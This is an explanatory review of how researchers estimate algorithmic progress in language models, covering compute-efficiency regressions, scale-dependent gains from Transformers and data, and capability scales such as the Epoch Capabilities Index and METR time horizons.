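| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | Scaling law with software that improves by calendar date | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, on updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | k from 12 LLaMA models, then record-setting models | C = k log F + b | 6× | 1–50× across families |
| Ho and colleagues, check | Ten overlapping capability bands | Fixed level | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
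| Ho and colleagues, single regression | All models with compute estimates | k and yearly rise in b fitted together | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| MIRI | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Fixed level | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted mean) | Scher's overall view: 20×, 2–200× (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025, no reasoning models | Regression with developer terms | About 3.4×, from 7.5× in total | None given for the yearly rate |
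| Epoch AI's 2026 review | Published estimates, about 1.1–300× with their error bars | Ho's judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Documents give different ranges depending on which of these estimates they cite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a gain of two to six times a year, based on one study from 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives three to 60 times a year. If yearly gains multiply, three years of sixfold gains would produce a total gain of about 200 times, and three years of 60-fold gains would produce about 200,000 times. *The Closing Window* concludes that a government monitoring large clusters of chips would have to keep lowering its threshold, and that monitoring would fail altogether if one consumer graphics card became enough to train a dangerous model.

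In his review, Ho still defends an estimate of "several times per year", because different methods and individual comparisons all point to fast progress. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scores far higher than GPT-3 on the older MMLU test with the same training compute, which suggests a gain of two to five times a year. Ho trusts the order of magnitude much more than any particular number, and says his own guess of tenfold might change from day to day.

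### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's rates measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after somebody has first reached it. He calls this catch-up progress. A takeoff forecast mainly needs frontier progress, which is how much software improvements raise the best capability that a given amount of compute can produce. Catch-up progress can be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Frontier progress is also harder to observe, because measuring it directly would require someone to train a huge model with outdated methods, which no company has a reason to do.

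The most capable model doesn't always have the best software, since a developer can make up for mediocre software with more chips. So Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, regardless of capability. This efficiency frontier advanced about ninefold a year, compared with sixfold for the models that set capability records.

One critic thought that this difference had distorted Scher's results. Many people believe that the developers of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used extra compute to make up for inefficient software. When such a model is the first to reach a capability level, the trend line for the compute required starts too high, and the next competent developer seems to have made an enormous advance. The critic proposed giving one rate for catching up with Llama and Grok, and another for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

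Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. He also noted that on three lines that include neither model, the requirement fell 16- to 26-fold a year. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause. But Scher had left out many closed models for lack of good compute figures. One was OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly took less compute than Grok 3. With o1 in the data, the line for that level might have started lower and fallen more slowly.

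Scher's and the critic's forecasts were closer than their argument suggests. In September 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later some developer would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. The critic expected even this smaller reduction to overstate software progress, because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks. The year is now over, but judging the forecasts requires a compute figure for the lowest-compute model to reach 65 and an index with the same composition as in 2025.

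Mertens and colleagues show that the two kinds of progress can differ greatly. Among models from large developers, the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell by a factor of 50 over their study period. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000. Among the highest-scoring models, however, compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and in their equation that increase alone accounts for more than the entire rise in the best score.

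### Differences between developers

*Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all developers have equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this can bias the estimate of software progress in either direction. If the developers with the most data also have the best software, their models do well partly because of that software. The equation has no term for a developer's software, so extra data looks more useful than it is and the estimate is too low. If developers with good software instead stop scaling early because they are already ahead of their competitors, the largest datasets belong to developers with worse software. Extra data then looks less useful than it is, and the estimate is too high.

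There is some evidence of a large upward bias. Controlled experiments, which keep the software fixed, put β at about 0.37, whereas the fit to published models gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so the published fit might overstate it about ninefold. This correction applies to the logarithm of the gain, so a threefold improvement each year would become an improvement of about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the method returned 16.5% when data and software quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating for his paper.

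Nobody has settled whether the correlation between compute and efficiency is positive or negative. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a shortage of chips pushes companies towards efficiency and risky new ideas, while companies with very large training runs may keep to proven recipes because failure costs them more. But the companies with the most compute also have efficiency advantages. The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives mixed evidence too. All ten large developers get more out of their compute than small ones do, but developers with bigger models also tend to be less efficient. The estimate of the second effect is large but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

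Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times. They also estimate that, even within one company and after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Adding or removing a few unusually efficient or inefficient models can therefore easily shift an estimate of threefold or sixfold yearly progress. Estimating k within one model family avoids this problem because the software stays the same, but it left Ho and colleagues with only twelve models.

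### Better data and borrowed capability

Tenfold progress every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with how similar the two networks are, according to Epoch AI's review, which suggests that most of the gain came from better data. Developers once trained on largely uncurated web pages, but they now filter and mix their data carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate more. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over a billion dollars in August 2025.

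Software progress includes better data, so counting gains from data doesn't make the totals wrong. But if much of the past gain came from data that companies bought from human experts, a takeoff model that attributes all of it to researchers' ideas could overstate what automated researchers would achieve.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes tried to separate the causes of a fall in training costs. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small open project, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, faster-running code for 2.5 and better data for 8. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed for training, together by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 a year. The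 breakdown is a plausibility check, and Byrnes describes himself as no expert, but it shows how modest yearly gains can compound into a large total.

A public contest gives a similar rate. Contestants train a small GPT-2-style network to a fixed text-prediction error as fast as they can, all using the same data. Gundlach uses their records in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* to estimate a gain of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or about 2.2-fold with better data included. Much of the gain from data may come from using it better, since GPT-2's developers probably went through a small dataset about a dozen times, while newer projects show the model each text once. Gundlach thinks better text, at the same quantity, gave only a two- to fourfold gain over the whole period. He and Byrnes looked at models of roughly GPT-2's ability, but some improvements save proportionally more compute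 in larger models.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, and other data generated by AI let a developer gain capability from models that someone else has already trained. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate to measure what compute achieves at the frontier. Scher kept them in, since developers who are catching up can use existing models. Each choice suits its question, but developers often don't disclose whether a model was distilled. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled even o3, a leading model when it came out, from GPT-4.5. Including the known cases changed the main estimate only from sixfold to fivefold, which is reassuring only if the list of known cases is reasonably complete.

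### What training compute includes

Training compute is the only quantity in these equations with a standard formula, but researchers don't always apply it to the same operations. The usual figure covers only pre-training, the long first training run on text. Mertens and colleagues also count fine-tuning data when developers report it, but most developers don't.

Reinforcement learning adds operations that this figure misses. The model first writes out attempts at a problem, and the developer then rewards the good ones and adjusts the network. Writing the attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Scher judged that all post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, with exceptions such as Grok 4. Post-training has become more important for frontier models. A 2025 analysis listed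 in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* concludes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

Leaving out post-training can make an estimate too high or too low. Counting the higher scores it produces but not the extra operations it uses makes new models look too efficient, while studying only pre-training, as Ho's team did in 2024, misses the improvement altogether. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Ho's guess of tenfold a year includes post-training, but it rests partly on intuition because there is so little public data on post-training.

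Generating training data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a developer trains a network of ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens, all written by a teacher model ten times larger. Training the network takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Generating the text takes two operations per token for each of the teacher's 100 billion parameters, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP in total. The two steps together use more than four times the usual figure, which counts only the final training run, and this excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

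Longer answers raise the score that goes into the equation without any extra training. Scher compared two models from the Chinese developer Qwen that came out seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. But it also reasons before it answers, and it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older model. Part of the apparent saving in training compute therefore came from using more compute to run the model. Scher considers this minor when asking whether a malicious group could do something at all, because running a model usually costs little. It matters more for AI that has to do a job at a competitive price. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they lacked data on the compute used to run them. When they added ten of these models back, training compute explained less of the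 progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

A count of operations also ignores how fast the chips carry them out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, including gains from better use of hardware. Byrnes suspects that this estimate involves double counting. If a company's chips drop from 60% to 40% of their rated speed when it builds a larger cluster, and its engineers then restore the 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain. Anyone who also counts the new chips in full will count that gain twice.

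The gain is a ratio, so an error that inflates every compute figure equally would cancel out, but an omission that grows over time would bias the estimate. If the true total was 1.1 times the published figure at the start of a two-year period and twice the published figure at the end, the measured gain would be about 1.35 times too high each year. A reported gain of sixfold per year would then correspond to a true gain of about 4.5-fold.

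Outsiders can calculate pre-training compute for many open-weight models because their developers publish the number of parameters and often the amount of data. For large closed models, the only source Mertens and colleagues knew of was the website LifeArchitect.ai, which publishes estimates. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of that. In the regression, GPT-4.5 is about 40 times less compute-efficient than Llama 2 70B, after accounting for developer and release date. GPT-4.5 may be that inefficient, but a compute estimate 40 times too high would give the same result. Compute remained the main driver of record scores when Mertens and colleagues dropped every model whose compute figure came from that website.

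None of the datasets in the table includes a model from 2026. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 166 on its capability index, but estimating how efficient its software is would also require a compute figure.

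## Experiments on gains that depend on scale

An experimenter can train small networks that differ in one respect and compare how much compute they need, instead of comparing released models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for some of the main changes in language models between 2012 and 2023. They wanted to know which inventions had produced the total gain for that period, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated at about 22,000-fold. In small networks, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. They concluded that most of the rest comes from a few improvements that save more compute as training runs get larger.

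### Removing one improvement at a time

The team started with a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time. They varied the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), how the network represents word order, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. They also varied the optimiser, which is the rule for turning errors into adjustments, and the schedule that sets the size of those adjustments during training. They trained every network on a sample of C4, a public collection of web text, and measured the compute each one needed to reach a fixed validation loss, which is the error in predicting text left out of the training data.

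Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. The largest gains, from the optimiser and from normalisation, were about twofold, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures predicts a 21.7-fold gain from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers could overestimate the total in the same way.

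Three other improvements were too hard to test cleanly, so the team took estimates from published research. These were threefold for better data, 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into fragments, and about twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each fragment. Multiplying these by the team's own first measurement of 6.3-fold gives about 60-fold, which is short of 22,000 by a factor of more than 350.

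### Two lines that diverge

To test whether larger networks could close this gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 11 million in the paper's first version and 20.5 million in a later revision. The team tuned the learning rate for each family, subtracted 1.9 from every loss to account for error that no model can remove, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales to the best results at each amount of compute.

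The Transformer's line was steeper than the LSTM's. In the first version, its gain over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. In the revision, the gains are 7.9-fold and 29-fold at the same two levels of loss. A "retro" Transformer with components from around 2017 and a Transformer trained with an older optimiser both had nearly the same slope as the modern one. Of the changes the team tested by training networks, only the move from LSTMs to Transformers clearly became more valuable with scale.

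The team found another such change by calculation. In 2020, Kaplan and others advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger networks. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the network 5.4 times larger and the training data only 1.9 times larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and others showed that the two should grow about equally, a change known as the Chinchilla rebalancing. Gundlach and colleagues assumed Hoffmann's equation for loss was correct and calculated how much compute the older rule would waste. By their formula, the waste is close to nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³.

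They then extended the lines to the training runs of later years, using the trend among notable models, whose compute grew about fourfold a year.

| Source of gain | First version, 2023 compute | First version, 2025 compute | Revision, 2023 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using the older rule for dividing compute | 725× | 846× | 352× |
| Rebalancing network size and data | 3.7× | nearly 10× | 3.7× |
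| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6× | about 2.5× | about 2.6× |
| Total gain over an LSTM | 6,930× | 21,400× | 3,360× |

Measured in orders of magnitude, the two changes that depend on scale make up about nine tenths of the total in each column. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the first version's 6,930-fold gain works out to 2.23-fold a year, and the revision's 3,360-fold gain to about 2.1-fold. Both are below the estimate from published models, which is roughly threefold a year. The first version's total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of three, and the revision's by a factor of six or seven. Better data, or many small improvements that the team did not study, might account for the difference.

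The estimated gain also depends on the trend line used for training compute. This one follows notable models in general rather than the largest ones, so it puts training compute in 2023 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, although GPT-3 had already used about 10²³ in 2020. On the same curves, the largest models would show bigger gains over an LSTM.

### How the baseline sets the rate

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem of choosing a baseline with a series of models that share one design, a modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts. Only the training compute changes, growing fourfold a year. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to a Transformer without mixture-of-experts stays at twofold, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

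The 63% comes entirely from increasing compute, which widens the gap between the two lines. It implies that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. This gain looks like software progress even though the developer has only bought more chips. Some of what looked like a stream of new ideas in the 2010s and 2020s may have been a few ideas whose advantage grows with compute, applied in ever larger training runs.

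The zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold gain at any scale, which is probably wrong. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. If they are right about that, the models in the example would also seem to improve against an ordinary Transformer, though more slowly than against an LSTM, and an even larger share of past progress would depend on scale.

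Software progress can also be measured with compute held fixed. Using the first version's curves, Forethought estimates that efficiency rose 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 for a developer who never trains with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. For a developer who keeps up with the trend in compute, it rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. Almost all of the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

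The first version of the paper reports only a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would predict over ten years. This is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gain it reports at a thirtieth of the compute. By Forethought's figure of 155-fold, software improved more than hardware even for small training runs.

### How much the small experiments can support

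The largest networks in these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTMs less than 10¹⁷. The project had only eight graphics processors, of a type from 2017, for all its training. Epoch AI's review calls going from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP a heroic extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, and notes that the strength of the scale effect might change with scale.

Small errors in the slopes lead to very large errors in the total over such a distance. A gain that rises 63% a year while compute grows fourfold is growing roughly as compute to the power 0.34, which multiplies it by 50 over five orders of magnitude. A true power of 0.24 would give a factor of 16, and 0.44 would give about 160. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes in the revision, one range of values gave totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and another gave 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The data therefore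 hardly constrain the total, and a close match with the 22,000-fold estimate would be weak evidence for either figure.

Estimates of the gain from the Transformer, which appeared in 2017, offer a partial check at intermediate scale. For that year, the extended lines give a gain of 77-fold in the revision and 91-fold in the first version. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes a gain of about 60-fold to the Transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates 20- to 50-fold from the training compute reported in the original Transformer paper. That paper's smaller Transformer matched or beat earlier translation systems with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, against 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for a rival. The comparison is loose, since the rival behind the 50-fold figure was an ensemble of convolutional networks, not a single LSTM. Still, all these estimates are well above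 sixfold, as expected if the gain grows with compute.

The LSTM may also have been less well tuned than the Transformer. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Historical LSTMs used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. Gundlach and colleagues turned dropout off, which reduced the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings could matter as much, and some might matter only in large networks, so a better-tuned LSTM could have a steeper line.

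The set-up may also bias the result in the opposite direction, because the Transformers trained on passages of only 128 fragments. Kaplan and others found in 2020 that Transformers scale better than LSTMs because they make use of long contexts, so longer passages might have widened the gap. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found steeper curves for Transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech, which supports the direction of the finding. The size of the slope difference is less certain.

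The experiments held data fixed and left out post-training, so they could not measure gains from either. Comparing datasets by loss is difficult because some texts are easier to predict than others. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the study claimed a tenfold gain for its best dataset. It covered only web text, not the expert-written and machine-generated data mentioned earlier.

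Epoch AI's strongest reason for doubting that scale explains everything is that capabilities had recently improved over about a year in which training compute grew little. Better data can explain that, but an improvement that helps only with more compute can't. The two explanations are compatible, because better data could itself make the curve steeper. Strict filtering of text may instead make it flatter, as research cited by Forethought found.

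The rebalancing figure also rests on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Hoffmann's afterwards. For many models, nobody outside the company knows how the developer chose the division between model size and training data. If some developers had already found a better balance by trial and error, they gained less from the switch than the formula implies.

### Sorting advances by their need for compute

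Sanderson and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier that the biggest advances need scale. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little or does harm at low compute. They classified the main changes in language models from published work, then tested some of them on small GPT-2-style networks of two sizes.

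*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter by one of the team, describes the results for a network of about 165 million parameters. Three advances classed as compute-independent, namely layer normalisation, FlashAttention and a method of encoding word order called RoPE, together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention, which saves memory that is scarce only in large models, gave no gain in training. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances produced "perhaps ~99%" of all historical gains, with most of that share coming from the Transformer and its descendants.

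The experiments support the claim that some gains depend on scale better than the claim that those gains are large. The compute-dependent changes hurt performance in the smaller network and only matched the baseline as the network grew, so the team never observed the large benefits that define the category. The evidence for those benefits comes from published comparisons, such as the translation results. Part of the 3.5-fold gain may also not be a saving in FLOP, because FlashAttention makes training faster without reducing the number of operations.

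The sorting rule also leaves room for judgement. The team based its sorting partly on whether a technique appeared only in the largest models, which they took as a sign of compute-dependence, but developers might adopt a technique in large models because of memory or cost. Judgements differ on mixture-of-experts, which Sanderson and colleagues classify as compute-dependent and Gundlach and colleagues gave a constant value. The main advantage of the later experiments is that they plot gain against compute, so techniques don't have to be sorted into two categories.

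Tom Davidson disagreed that researchers need frontier-scale runs to find such advances. He argued that they can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few training runs take place at the frontier. Josephson replied that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of advanced chips at a leading company, enough to reveal many effects that an independent researcher would miss. This reply concedes much of Davidson's point, because if medium-sized experiments are enough, the advantage lies with anyone who can afford those, a much larger group than the companies that can afford the biggest runs.

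DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with either view. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. A developer with limited access to chips had clearly gained a lot from software. But according to Josephson, the most valuable techniques DeepSeek used were compute-dependent, and it still had far more computing power than a university has.

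### Larger networks in 2026

No published experiment from 2026 repeats the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers at larger scale. The closest is *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026), which compares variants of the Transformer with a standard one. Chen and colleagues found several design changes that alter the slope of the scaling curve, although researchers usually expect such changes to shift the curve without altering its slope. The most successful variant starts with few layers and gains more during training, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth later.

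This variant reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The team then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter network with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit the curve. Its loss matched the curve's prediction, and the reduction was by a factor of 1.8. They project a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. They also tuned the training recipe separately for each design, which reduces the risk that a poorly tuned baseline creates a difference in slope.

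The result, obtained at a thousand times the scale of the earlier experiments, makes it more plausible that gains can grow with compute, but the effect is much weaker. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the projected gain grows by only about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM more than doubles. If most recent inventions resemble this one, the increase in their gains as compute grows would add only a few per cent a year to measured software progress, and the large effect would be limited to one rare design change, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer.

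Results from the same network hint at the importance of data. The network matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of standard tests with about a twentieth of the compute. The new design accounts for only a factor of 1.8 in that 20-fold saving. The other factor of 11 comes from everything else that changed after 2020, including the training text, and can be observed in a single run without extrapolating to a larger scale. Chen and colleagues did not try to divide the factor of 11 further.

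### If the result holds

*Algorithmic progress in language models* treats software as improving over time, whereas Gundlach and colleagues argue that it improves largely because compute grows. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their case against the simple product of software and compute and calls it conclusive, which is more than experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP can justify. The appendix also suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a lasting shortage of chips, they might look for methods that favour small runs, as some university groups already do. Past gains at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve during such a shortage.

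Forethought draws a similar distinction between two views of how researchers find improvements. In the first, they draw from a fixed pool of ideas, and an idea found two years late is as useful as it would have been if found immediately. In the second, each new level of compute opens a further pool. Ideas also become easier to spot, because a method that beats the old one a hundredfold will stand out even if the researcher implements it badly. Forecasters can then infer little about later pools from earlier ones, so progress at fixed compute could be slower or faster than they would expect from the historical record.

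It is still uncertain whether the second picture fits the training that matters most today. Forethought expects reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to depend strongly on scale, because a model must solve some problems before a developer can reward it for doing so, and small models stop improving early. But nobody has published a curve of compute savings for this kind of training. Producing one would require a measure of how well skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and the result would also depend on the data and training that came before.

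Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale affects proposals to limit AI development. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If much of that fall depends on larger runs, the cap would remain effective for longer than its designers feared, and there would be less need to restrict research. A plan called AI 2040 would instead let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. Forethought thinks that slowing this progress would be harder than it looks, because each increase in compute would make the next algorithmic improvement easier to find.

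## Scales for measuring capability

To estimate how much compute a software improvement saves, forecasters need to know when two models are equally capable. A single benchmark can show this only for models released within a few years of each other. Models from 2020 all score close to zero on a benchmark hard enough to separate the best models of 2026, and current models all get nearly full marks on one that separated the models of 2020. Forecasters therefore use scales that combine many tests. The two most influential are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. The best models rise in a fairly straight line on a graph of the ECI, but increasingly steeply on a graph of time horizons in hours.

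### Fitting the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates the ECI with the method that Ho and colleagues introduced in their *Rosetta Stone* paper. Each model m has an unknown capability C, and each benchmark b has an unknown difficulty D and an unknown slope α. Ho and colleagues assume that

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%. Slopes are steep on benchmarks whose questions are about equally hard, because a small improvement in capability then takes a model from failing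 most of them to passing most of them.

A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with the same values for every model and benchmark, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still get comparable numbers, because other models were tested on both sets of benchmarks. Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, and a score near zero is compatible with almost any gap between the benchmark's difficulty and the model's capability.

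The scores can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the differences matter. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 also leaves them unchanged. So Ho and colleagues chose one benchmark, WinoGrande, which tests common sense in reading short sentences, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. One unit is then the improvement that takes a model from 50% to 73% on WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that GPT-5 gets about 150.

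Ho and colleagues used neither dates nor training compute in the fit, so they did not assume the steady rise they found, which was about 0.55 units a year for the best models. The formula also predicts scores fairly well, accounting on average for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Its errors follow a pattern, with several Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

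A company's lead therefore depends partly on the mix of benchmarks, which no rule determines. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would make its questions count twice. OpenAI tracks progress with its own version of the index, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference could come from the models, the periods or the choice of benchmarks.

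### What survives a change of scale

Calling GPT-5 "66% more capable" than GPT-4 is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 is 66% higher than GPT-4's 1.60, but adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would fit the scores equally well and shrink the difference to 1%. A ratio of growth rates is safer because it doesn't depend on the size of a point or the position of the zero. For example, according to the futurist Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, METR estimates that Anthropic's internal version of the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

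A finding that progress has sped up might not hold on a second scale that keeps the models in the same order but stretches some parts of the first scale more than others. Suppose a doubling of the time horizon takes 5 points low on the scale and 10 points high on it. The best models gain 10 points in one year, low on the scale, and 20 points in a later year, high on the scale. Progress has become twice as fast in points, but it hasn't changed in doublings, because the models gained two doublings in each year. If they had kept gaining 10 points a year, progress would have been steady in points but half as fast in doublings in the later year.

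| Statement | After shifting and stretching the whole scale | After bending it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B | Still true | Still true |
| A new method reaches model A's level with a third of the compute | Still true | Still true |
| Capability grew twice as fast this year as last year | Still true | May be false |
| Model A is 20% more capable than model B | May be false | May be false |

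The second row covers only direct comparisons between equally capable models, which excludes Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate of software progress. They converted a rise in capability into compute using a slope they measured on other models, so their result depends on the spacing of the scale.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that we can't tell from benchmark scores which spacing between models is right. In the ECI, the spacing comes from the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rises from 27% to 50% and from 88% to 95% each count as one unit. Researchers use this curve by convention, and other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem by itself, because the broad trend would look much the same with another reasonable curve.

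He worries more about the benchmarks. Designers aim them at what current and upcoming models can almost do, so the tests change along with the models. Suppose progress slows down, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of difficulty than the last. Small improvements would then raise scores a lot, and AI could seem to advance as quickly as before. The fit is supposed to correct for this by giving such benchmarks steeper slopes, but that works only if the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. Without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

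Lewis suspects that something similar happened in 2024, when both the ECI and time horizons began to rise faster. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning models that arrived around the same time. He admits that this is far from conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* concedes that the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work, because the measures with faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

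More carefully designed benchmarks would solve only part of the problem. If they all had a slope of 1, one unit of capability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 on every benchmark, so the unit would have a definite meaning. But it would measure only skill at answering benchmark questions. How that skill relates to writing good software or choosing good experiments would still be unknown, and the relationship might not be linear.

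### Measuring difficulty in hours

METR gets the difficulty of a task from people instead of inferring it from AI scores. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. An AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools such as a command line, then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

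P(success) = σ(α × (log h − log t))

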